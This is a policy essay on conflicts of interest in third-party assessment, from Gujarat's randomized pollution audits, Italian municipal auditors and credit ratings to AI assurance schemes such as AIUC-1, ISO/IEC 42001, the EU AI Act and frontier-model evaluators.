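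The researchers and the board ran an experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, choosing about half at random for a new system that covered the audits for 2009 and 2010. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study, enough to do the work and make a modest profit. Engineering colleges then repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks and at the same spot in the plant. The colleges audited a different class of factory, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked.

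In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors, judged by how closely their readings matched the colleges', earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

Late that year the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, and these showed how unreliable the ordinary audits were. The legal limit for dust and soot was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the limit, and placed 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. If factories had been carefully controlling their emissions to stay just under the limit, the colleges should have found the same cluster there as the auditors did.

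Across all pollutants, 56% of the colleges' readings at plants under the old system met the standard, while the auditors reported a figure 29 percentage points higher. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. It didn't end false reporting, since auditors still reported 39% of dust readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the result, and neither can a lack of skill, because a firm that measures honestly at one plant knows how to do so at another. Security research has no comparison this good of the same assessor's work for a paying client and for someone else.

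### Cleaner water, but little change in the air

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had never filed an audit report. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the four economists' own research centre, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants. But in the journal article, only water pollution clearly fell. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from no change.

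The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. This fits how the board punished violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where factories expected the board to act on them. A stricter security assessment might also achieve little if the bank or agency that receives it never reads it.

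The researchers tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of the cleaner environment at $7,300. They warn that both figures depend on strong assumptions.

### A package with parts that depend on each other

The plants in the new system got random assignment, the flat fee and the repeat checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately.

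The accuracy bonus started a year later, which provides some evidence about its effect. Reported pollution at new-system plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, with no similar jump at the other plants. Since the researchers didn't assign the bonus at random, something else could have changed for those plants at the same time. The evidence about repeat checks is weaker. When the colleges began checking plants under the old system, auditors who had recently been checked at one of them became more accurate at others. If this result is right, expecting a check matters even when the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

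Duflo and colleagues argue that each part would have been much weaker alone. Without checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or return some of it to the factory. With checks but no random assignment, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency, because factories could seek it out. With random assignment but no control over the price, the fee might not cover the cost of an honest audit.

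In the earlier model of leniency, random assignment lowers the chance of losing the client (q), repeat checks raise the chance of discovery (d), and a good fee raises the loss from being caught (L). The model leaves out bribes. A factory can still bribe an assigned auditor, but the bribe has to be bigger when the auditor expects a check.

### From experiment to policy

Gujarat adopted a version of the new system statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the board can influence the choice. Clients still pay for the audit, but the price is fixed and they can't shop around for an auditor. 3ie, which funded the evaluation, adds that academic auditors recheck the work. Neither account mentions an accuracy bonus or reports whether false readings stayed low after 2015. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the gains could fade if the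 checkers began colluding with the auditors.

3ie credits the reform's adoption partly to broad agreement among the board, the factories and the auditors that the old system wasn't working. PCI assessors and merchants have not shown the same dissatisfaction with their system, so a similar reform would be politically harder in payment security.

India has since extended part of the idea nationally. Rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment of environmental auditors and leave fees to later guidelines. They also bar an auditor from auditing a project for which it prepared the environmental impact assessment. But under another clause, an auditor's duties still include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company behind the project). Some companies might still pick their own auditor, depending on how officials read it.

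### Random assignment without the other parts

Italy tried random assignment alone, for the professional auditors who review municipal budgets. Their work is closer to security assessment because it doesn't rely on physical measurements such as chimney emissions. Mayors used to choose their own municipality's auditors, but in 2011, under pressure to reduce the national debt, the government replaced the mayors' choice with a lottery. The lottery reached each municipality when its auditor's three-year term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared municipalities that switched early with those still waiting.

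Before the reform, 31% of the auditors lived in the municipality they checked and 57% got a second term. After it, both figures were about 1% or less. Municipalities with a randomly chosen auditor increased their debt repayments by 9% and their net budget surplus by 8%. They did this without cutting spending, mainly by collecting more property tax from people who had been avoiding it.

The effect was stronger where the previous auditor had been in a first term. That auditor could still hope for reappointment, and so had more reason to please the mayor than one in a second term. This is some of the most direct evidence that the client's power to keep or drop an auditor affects the result, apart from any payment for a particular finding.

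Vannutelli measured the health of city finances, though, not the accuracy of audits. Italian municipal auditors advise on the budget as well as check it, so better advice may explain some of the improvement. The lottery also brought in thousands of new auditors, who accounted for most of the effect in small municipalities, so new people mattered there as well as new incentives. But finances also improved in larger municipalities, where the law allowed only experienced auditors.

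According to a later version of the paper's abstract, the benefits were larger when the auditor had more expertise, and Vannutelli suggests a possible trade-off between bias and information. A mayor may choose a friend, but may also choose someone who knows the town's accounts, just as a software vendor may pick a laboratory that knows its product. Even a reform with good results can lose political support. In December 2019 large municipalities regained the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

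### Who pays for a bond rating

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. According to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), the two largest agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's, settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage-backed securities that contributed to the financial crisis. But those settlements can't show what the agencies would have done if investors had paid instead.

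S&P's history offers a better test, because S&P charged investors for its ratings until 1974, while Moody's started charging issuers in 1970. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P still charged investors. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

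The rise was limited to bonds where S&P had a stronger conflict of interest, because it could expect a high fee or the issuer had weaker credit. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too. But the comparison doesn't show which ratings were more accurate. Investors have their own interests, and S&P might have been too harsh when investors paid.

*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, an agency paid by its subscribers. Rapid Ratings identified borrowers at risk of default sooner and ranked borrowers' risk more accurately. This is weaker evidence of how payment affects ratings than S&P's switch is, because Moody's and Rapid Ratings also use different methods.

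Selling a client other services has a related effect. In India, credit rating agencies that earned such income from an issuer rated its securities an average of 0.3 notches higher than other agencies did, and the difference grew with the income. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from AA− to AA. Within the same rating category, issuers that had bought other services defaulted more often, so their better ratings didn't reflect lower risk. The average difference is modest, but it could matter to a borrower just below the grade that many investors require.

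Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2019), in *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, found that investor-paid rating agencies lost some of their lead in timing over issuer-paid agencies after US regulatory reforms between 2002 and 2006. The reforms may have made issuer-paid agencies quicker without changing who paid them, although the scandals that prompted the reforms could have had the same effect.

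### Company auditors and their inspectors

Researchers who studied company auditors in the same period disagreed about the effect of selling other services. In 2002, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found that companies that bought more of these services from their auditor were more likely to just meet analysts' forecasts and made larger discretionary accounting adjustments, both of which can be signs that managers have manipulated profits. In 2003, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew reported that the finding about adjustments depended heavily on how researchers controlled for the companies' performance.

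Other studies found no harm. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no link between the consulting fees that financially distressed companies paid their auditors and whether the auditors warned that the companies might not survive. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz found that companies that bought tax services from their auditor later made fewer corrections to their accounts, perhaps because the tax work taught the auditor more about the business. This supports Lippman's argument that advising and assessing require similar knowledge.

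These null results don't prove that selling advice is safe, because companies choose how much to buy, and well-run ones may buy more. But they make the case for banning advice weaker than the case for taking the choice of auditor away from the client. The studies also looked at company accounts, and the effect could be larger in security assessment, where the assessor may have designed the firewall it checks.

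The evidence on inspections is more encouraging. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron collapsed, select some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditor collected enough evidence to support its opinion, without redoing the audit.

Some foreign governments refused to let the board inspect auditors in their countries, even when those auditors' clients sold shares in the United States. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits.

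Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, and auditors can protect themselves by giving too many warnings. But extra caution alone wouldn't easily explain why the accounts improved. The result suggests that supervision can improve audits even when the client still pays the auditor, and that inspectors can do useful work by reviewing the auditor's files.

### When weaker companies want the badge

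A certificate can also mislead because of who applies for it. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman compared certified sites with others in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, using safety ratings from the service SiteAdvisor. About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's ratings, compared with 2.5% of the rest, according to Edelman's summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*. Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this.

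Economists call this adverse selection. Dubious shops have more reason to apply for an easy seal because they may gain a lot from it, while shops that customers already trust gain little. Edelman found that BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, had limited but positive value to consumers.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's conclusion, replying that on average 12% of applicants didn't earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both claims are consistent with Edelman's conclusion, because if bad sites were more likely to apply, the ones that passed could still be worse than average after making their changes. A better defence is that TRUSTe certified privacy practices, whereas SiteAdvisor looked at problems such as spam and unsafe downloads. The seal might have been accurate about privacy and still have given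 visitors a false sense of safety.

Adverse selection should be weaker where certification is compulsory, as it is for many online shops under PCI DSS. But shops can still choose their scanning vendor, and those with the worst security have the most to gain from a lenient one. Assigning vendors at random would stop these shops from choosing the most lenient ones.

### From smoke to security

The colleges in Gujarat could put the same kind of instrument in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Some security findings are almost as easy to recheck. A second assessor can check whether a database is open to the internet or whether an administrator can log in with only a password. Judgments are much harder to recheck, such as whether an alternative control gives enough protection or whether a laboratory has searched hard enough for unknown flaws. Two honest experts might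 disagree, and there is no true value to check their answers against.

Even for simple findings, a difference in skill can look like leniency. In the planted-fault test, some scanners detected far more weaknesses than others in the same shop. If the best scanner had been used to recheck the others' results, an honest vendor with a weaker scanner could have looked lenient.

The client's system may also change between the assessment and the recheck. Factory emissions also vary from day to day, so Duflo and colleagues averaged many readings, which tends to cancel out random changes but not a consistent bias. A security scheme could average its recheck results in the same way. Suppose rechecks find an average of two serious unreported faults per client for one assessor and 0.5 for the others. If the scheme assigned clients at random and each assessor had enough of them, changes to the systems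 would be unlikely to explain the difference. Keeping a copy of the relevant settings from the day of the assessment would also help.

The averages are reliable only over many assessments, and product evaluation, unlike scanning, has too few. A laboratory that evaluates ten products a year would have only two rechecked under a 20% rule. At 2004 prices for a basic firewall evaluation, repeating one in five would also add an average of $20,000 to $34,000 per product. Reviewing the laboratory's files, as the inspectors of company auditors do, would be cheaper, but it would miss anything the laboratory failed to record.

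| Part of the Gujarat package | Does it depend on repeat measurement? | Evidence for the part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | No | Better municipal finances in Italy |
| Flat fee from a central pool | No, but someone has to estimate what honest work costs | None from these studies |
| Repeat checks | A full repeat does; a file review needs good records and written reasons | Inspections of company auditors, and a tentative result from Gujarat |
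| Pay for accuracy | Yes, unless the scheme plants faults and knows the right answer | The jump in reported pollution in Gujarat's second year |

Random assignment and pooled payment are therefore the easiest parts to transfer to security in principle, but their terms would have to change. A cloud service with hundreds of components takes far longer to assess than a small shop, so the fee would have to vary with the work. Assessors also need time to learn a complicated system, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where that learning is expensive. A scheme could choose at random among assessors with the right expertise and exclude any that had advised the client.

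An assessor assigned from a pool no longer depends on the client but may start to depend on the scheme owner that runs the pool. The owner could want a particular result, as FedRAMP's need for GCC High showed. Gujarat's software reduces this risk by taking the choice of auditor away from officials too, but it wouldn't help if the scheme owner could quietly remove strict assessors from the list.

Accuracy pay is the riskiest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. It rewarded auditors for agreeing with the colleges that rechecked their work, which made sense because both were measuring the same smoke. In security, the same formula could lower an assessor's pay for finding a flaw that the rechecker missed. Evaluators overlooked the EUCLEAK flaw about 80 times, so a laboratory that spotted it early might have received the lowest rate.

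## Who writes AI assurance standards and who assesses against them

AI assurance is an outside check of an AI system or its developer that lets others rely on claims about safety or security. The standards are new, but several of the assessors also do older kinds of security assessment. Schellman, which has sat on the PCI assessor roundtable and also works for FedRAMP clients, now audits AI agents under a private standard called AIUC-1. Coalfire and BSI also audit AI agents under AIUC-1. Coalfire was one of the two firms Microsoft hired to assess GCC High, and BSI's Japanese subsidiary is on the PCI roundtable.

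These firms bring experience and a business model in which the client picks the assessor. AIUC-1 is unusual in how much of the work the scheme owner does itself.

### How an AI agent gets an AIUC-1 certificate

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions, such as issuing refunds or searching customer records, often without a person approving each one. Companies that sell agents have to convince buyers that the agent won't leak their data or refund the wrong customer. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025 to help sellers do this. AIUC's first investors put in $15 million and included Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025).

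Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the certification process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first compares the client's policies and safeguards with the standard, then helps the client add whatever is missing. Next, AIUC tests the agent with prompts meant to make it misbehave, for example by revealing private data or misusing a tool. Finally, an outside firm such as Schellman audits the evidence.

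AIUC, rather than the auditor, makes the final certification decision. In its *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, the company explains that it issues the certificate itself after reviewing the assessment materials. Common Criteria certifiers also make the final decision, but they are usually government bodies and haven't helped the vendor prepare.

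At least seven firms audit against AIUC-1 or are qualifying to do so. Sensiba, an accounting firm, lists six: itself, Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. BSI offers the same kind of audit (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). New auditors have provisional accreditation until they complete a "witness audit", in which an observer watches them work. Coalfire (2026) announced provisional accreditation in May, and Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation in November. Although a witness audit is a good test of skill, it tests independence poorly because an auditor is unlikely to favour a client while someone is watching.

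### Advice, tests and certificates from one company

AIUC has a clear conflict of interest when it tests safeguards it recommended. If it recommends a filter to stop an agent from revealing customer records, and its test then gets records out, its own advice looks poor. CMMC's three-year ban would prohibit AIUC from doing both, and even PCI's looser rule would require a different employee to do the testing. AIUC may do that, but its description of the process to the Financial Stability Board doesn't mention it.

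AIUC's help in repairing an agent probably makes it safer, which also benefits a buyer who wants it to be safe when it starts work. But the buyer can't tell how hard AIUC looked for remaining problems.

Using a separate auditor removes part of the conflict. Schellman describes itself as an assessor only and gives no advice, so it has no consulting work to protect and isn't assessing its own fixes. But its claim that no conflicts of interest cloud its conclusions goes too far. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the client chooses its auditor and that auditors compete for repeat business.

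The auditor also depends on AIUC. If Schellman fails an agent after AIUC has helped prepare it and run the technical tests, Schellman is contradicting the company that accredits it. That could make an auditor lenient even if the client had no influence. Control over accreditation also lets AIUC punish careless auditors, so whether it makes audits stricter or more lenient depends on what AIUC wants.

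Like AIUC, the PCI council accredits its own assessors, but it doesn't scan merchants' websites or help them close gaps. The security researcher Zack Korman, whose criticism Zeltser reports, argues that AIUC's combination of roles creates conflicts at every step.

### Does selling insurance make AIUC stricter?

AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents, and its founders argue that this gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. In *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), an interview published by Orrick, a law firm that helped develop AIUC-1, AIUC chief executive Rune Kvist describes the certificate and the insurance as two ways to create confidence between agent companies and their customers.

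Zeltser compares AIUC with the credit rating agencies that borrowers paid before the 2008 crisis. The comparison is imperfect because those agencies didn't sell insurance on the bonds they rated. In the earlier model of leniency, insurance could raise both the loss from a bad certificate (L) and the chance of discovering it (d), because a customer who makes a claim brings the evidence to the insurer.

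How much AIUC would lose depends on its contract with the insurer that pays the claims. According to GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026), a podcast with AIUC and Schellman, the insurance comes through Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers sell cover. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes AIUC's exposure as commission and contingent commission on policies that a partner insurer carries. Contingent commission is a bonus that the insurer typically pays only if the policies are profitable.

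Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 clients each pay a $100,000 premium, for a total of $10 million. AIUC earns a fixed commission of 15% ($1.5 million) and a further 5% ($500,000) if claims stay below $5 million. A careless certificate leads to a $2 million claim. If the other claims total $1 million, the insurer pays the $2 million and AIUC loses nothing. If they total $4 million, AIUC loses its $500,000 bonus but keeps the $1.5 million.

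AIUC would also suffer if its partner stopped trusting its certificates, so it has an incentive to keep them reliable. But that incentive is much weaker than the insurer's, and it would be more convincing if the insurer tested some of the agents itself.

Insurance also gives AIUC no direct reason to worry about a certified client that doesn't buy a policy. If a client buys one, the insurer can charge a higher premium for a risky agent, but the agent's customers see the same certificate that a safer agent would get. Some harms also never lead to a claim. For example, a job applicant may never find out that an agent wrongly rejected them.

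Kvist says that insurers were often involved in the standards that worked best. But an insurer's interest in safety doesn't rule out misuse. Hartford Steam Boiler had a strong reason to prevent explosions because it insured boilers, yet one of its executives still helped misuse the boiler code.

### Who influences AIUC-1

AIUC developed the standard with Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, according to a KPMG announcement. AIUC also has a consortium of more than 250 security leaders from large companies. Many of these companies presumably buy AI agents, so the people who rely on the certificates have input that cardholders lack at PCI. It isn't clear whether the consortium votes on the text or only advises on it.

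Assessors became more closely connected to AIUC-1 in October 2026, when the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) partnered with AIUC, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The joint offering combines AIUC-1 with the AICPA's own framework, SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Accountants sell SOC 2 audits, so their professional body is now promoting a standard that creates more work for them. This is a conflict of interest in standard-writing if the AICPA also has a say in what AIUC-1 requires, but the partnership announcement doesn't establish that it does.

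SOC 2 has its own problems with client pressure. The Journal of Accountancy has reported accountants' warnings that the push for high-volume SOC work may reduce quality and objectivity. If clients choose a firm for a quick SOC 2 audit and get an AIUC-1 assessment in the same package, the same pressure could affect both.

AIUC also tries to influence public rules. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, it asked for more independent review of high-risk AI in finance, which could bring it customers. It disclosed this commercial interest and said that its recommendations were therefore "outcome-based and vendor-neutral". The recommendations mostly fit that description. Under AIUC's proposed wording, a bank could use its own staff for the review if they were independent of the developers. AIUC also warned that certificates don't prove an agent is set up safely at a particular bank,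 which doesn't help it sell certification. But its worked example used AIUC-1's control numbers, and it sent the board a copy of the standard's requirements.

The vendor seeking a certificate has some influence over what it covers. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which system to submit, and with which tools and data. Narrow security targets cause the same problem in the Common Criteria. A refund agent could pass with a $50 limit and then be deployed at a shop with a $5,000 limit. AIUC offered the Financial Stability Board a definition of an agent in July 2026, so it could easily add one to AIUC-1 if it hasn't done so since Zeltser wrote.

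### ISO/IEC 42001 separates more of the roles

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. It covers how an organization assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and handles problems. A company certified against it can still run an agent that leaks data, because the certifier examines the management system rather than testing each product by attacking it.

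Delegates from national standards bodies wrote the standard in a joint ISO and IEC committee. In Britain, BSI runs the national committee on AI, ART/1. Its members include Esther Mallowah, head of tech policy at ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants. Some of ICAEW's members work for firms that sell AI audits, so the assessors' side is represented on the committee. One seat is far too little to suggest that assessors have captured the committee, and accountants know a lot about making audits consistent.

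BSI has more roles than ICAEW. It publishes the British edition of the standard and has certified companies such as KPMG Australia against it. In 2025 it published ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for certifiers that audit AI management systems. BSI therefore has to follow rules that a committee it hosts helped write. Competition from other certifiers limits what BSI could gain from this, as it does with ISO/IEC 27001.

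An outside accreditor also checks BSI's work. In November 2025, BSI became the first certifier that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). Certifiers pay their accreditors, and BSI has three, so accreditation involves a weaker form of the client-pays conflict. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore overstates the case when it argues that accreditation ensures that certifiers are competent and independent. Still, an accreditor that neither advises the certifier's clients nor issues their certificates is a better supervisor than AIUC can be of its own scheme.

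Accredited certifiers are still scarce in some places. As of September 2026, the accreditor for Australia and New Zealand had approved only four for ISO/IEC 42001 (Lagonsin, 2026, *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*). Other certifiers can sell unaccredited certificates, and buyers may not notice the difference.

ISO/IEC 42006 includes rules on impartiality, conflicts of interest and the use of outside auditors, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*. But certifiers can still sell some help before the audit. Coalfire's *Comprehensive Security, Privacy, AI, and Quality Audits* describes an optional readiness assessment led by one of the company's lead auditors, including a mock audit by the staff of its certification body. A mock audit that only lists gaps isn't consulting in the usual sense, but it does create a smaller conflict of interest, because an auditor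 who finds a serious fault in the real audit may have to explain why nobody noticed it in the mock one.

UKAS defends the slow, consensus-based way of writing standards, arguing that it gives AI assurance its credibility because many interested parties take part. AIUC can update its standard every quarter, partly because fewer people have to agree. Frequent updates are a serious advantage for technology that changes this fast, but they also mean that a controversial change could take effect before outsiders have had time to object.

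### When the EU AI Act requires an outside assessor

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to show that the systems comply with it before selling them. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider assesses the system itself. These cases involve no outside assessor who could have a conflict of interest, but the relying party has only the provider's word that the system complies.

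The main exception among the listed uses is biometrics, such as remote face recognition. A provider of these systems may assess itself only if it has fully applied European standards that the Commission has recognized for this purpose. Otherwise, it needs an outside assessor, called a notified body. AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing law for those products, which often already requires a notified body.

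Under the AI Act, providers of biometric systems can do without an outside assessor once the standards for those systems are finished. JTC 21, a joint technical committee of the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards. Its experts come from national standards bodies, and many work for technology companies or consultancies. An assessor on the committee could benefit from delay, whereas at PCI assessors can get more work from a longer standard. Providers on the committee would want the standards finished soon, and preferably easy to meet. There is no public evidence that assessors have delayed the work.

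The Act bars notified bodies from doing anything that threatens their independence of judgment, and it names consultancy in particular. It places fewer limits on the choice of assessor, since a provider can normally pick any suitable notified body. But when police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place, and the provider cannot choose its assessor.

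Most of these rules aren't in force yet, so there is little record of how notified bodies behave under the Act. The 2024 text set start dates of August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the Parliament and member states have since backed new dates of December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products.

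| Route | Who writes the requirements | Who approves the assessors | Who picks the assessor | Who makes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, with outside advice | AIUC | The client | AIUC |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Committees of national standards bodies | Accreditation bodies | The client | The certifier |
| EU AI Act, biometrics with an outside assessor | EU lawmakers, with details from European standards committees | National authorities | Usually the provider | The notified body |
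| EU AI Act, most other listed uses | The same | Nobody | Nobody | The provider |

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers don't need a certificate from a notified body, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. These experts would work for the regulator instead of the developer, much like the colleges that rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat.

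### AEF-1 and the evaluators of advanced models

Outside organizations also test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. AEF-1 is a standard for this work. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organizations that includes METR and Transluce, both of which evaluate AI models. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for the evaluator's access to the system, its independence from the developer, and openness about how the evaluation was done.

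The people who wrote the standard therefore do the work it governs, which is a rule-writing conflict. Like the PCI roundtable, they could make it harder for newcomers to qualify. They could also ask for more access than a test needs, because access is valuable to researchers. But the conditions mostly give evaluators more power to resist developers, which also serves the people who rely on the results. Evaluators probably know better than anyone how a developer can restrict a test.

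Developers have written their own guidance. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes the practices of the forum's members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It says that outside assessments can confirm developers' findings and add independence "in appropriate contexts". The word "appropriate" leaves much of the decision about when to use an outside assessment to the developer, just as it left much to the assessor in the remote-access example, so a developer can skip an assessment that might go badly.

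Governments have begun to write guidance too. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out good practice for outside evaluators. The network's ten members include the United States, the European Union and Kenya. Governments don't sell evaluations, so they have less to gain from the wording, although several also want their own AI industries to grow.

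Some evaluators don't depend on developers for money. According to Tech Policy Press, philanthropy has helped fund independent assessments, but the funding is unpredictable and too small. These evaluators can still depend on developers for access, and banning payment wouldn't change that. If a developer gives an evaluator two weeks with an unreleased model and the evaluator publishes a harsh report, the developer might offer two days next time, or nothing. Lost access would then replace lost fees in the earlier model.

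### How independent are AI audits today?

The broadest recent evidence comes from *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, an August 2026 review by Davis, Martin and Moon. They studied audits that look beyond the AI model to how it works with other software, people and organizations. They screened 4,259 documents, kept 58, and found that most of the audits in them lacked an external, independent auditor. Developers of the audited system took part in 46.6% of the audits. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification.

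These figures are less damning than they seem. Almost two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method instead of carrying out an audit with an existing one, so they aren't evidence of how real auditors behave. Over half didn't specify who the auditor was, which doesn't prove that the auditor worked for the developer. Davis and colleagues also report that nearly 75% of the audits were internal, right after noting that only a quarter involved outside vendors. If they derived the first figure from the second, it is weak evidence, because an independent auditor can work without vendors.

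The review's searches took place in November 2024, before AIUC-1 existed, and mostly covered academic databases. It is a good guide to what researchers had written about AI audits by then, but not to the certificates companies are buying now.

Its strongest finding may be about access. In an audit of AstraZeneca, the drug company's dependence on outside suppliers of data and models limited what the auditors could examine. Researchers auditing the hiring company Pymetrics looked at only one product because they couldn't get access to others. Both problems can occur even when the auditor isn't lenient. An honest outsider who sees only part of a system can write an accurate report on that part, as Coalfire and Kratos may have done with GCC High.

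*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly finds that even the best outside assessments of the leading AI developers lack key features that are standard in more established industries. One of its authors, Rajiv Dattani, co-founded AIUC and has a commercial interest in more auditing. However, Davis and colleagues found the same obstacle with access in a different set of audits, so that point doesn't depend on Dattani's word.

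### No evidence yet of lax AI certificates

There seems to be no public evidence that an assessor knowingly or carelessly passed an AI system that should have failed AIUC-1, or a company that should have failed ISO/IEC 42001. Korman and Zeltser criticize how AIUC-1 is organized but don't accuse anyone of issuing a bad certificate. Mindgard repeats their criticism, though it also says the standard itself is substantive.

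This is weak evidence about the quality of the certificates. AIUC-1 dates only from 2025, and no one seems to have published a test of it like the one Rahaman and colleagues ran on PCI scanners, which used an online shop with planted faults. Those scanners had been on sale for years before the test showed which faults they missed.

Lax assessment will also be harder to prove for AI agents than for online shops, because an agent can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose an agent leaks private data in response to one test prompt in 1,000, at random. An honest assessor who tries 1,000 prompts has about a 37% chance of seeing no leak. If a second assessor then finds one, the first may have been unlucky rather than lax.

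To separate bad luck from leniency, a researcher could plant a fault in an agent that appears in one response out of ten. An assessor who tried 100 prompts that could trigger it would miss it by chance less than once in 30,000 times. AIUC runs the technical tests for every client, so a few such agents could reveal a lot about the whole scheme, as a single purchase did for each PCI scanner. For the same reason, a gap in AIUC's tests could affect every certificate it issues. AIUC itself warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence".

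## Which safeguards could carry over to AI assurance

A firm that assesses online shops may have hundreds of clients and can afford to lose one. The most capable AI models, often called frontier models, come from a handful of developers. An assessor paid equally by five of them would lose a fifth of its income if one left. The developers also know every assessor in the field, so a researcher can't easily pose as an ordinary client, as Rahaman and colleagues did with their online shop.

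Qualified assessors are scarce. A Fortune opinion piece (2026) supporting a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, argues that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. Demand for outside assessors may soon grow quickly because California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). Many people who could do this work used to work for a developer. Developers commonly pay staff partly in shares, so an assessor's new recruit may own shares in the company under review.

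The test methods are also unsettled. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods. Developers also control access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, they usually share non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

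### Who chooses and pays under the new laws

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, but the developer can still replace the auditor the next year after a fail.

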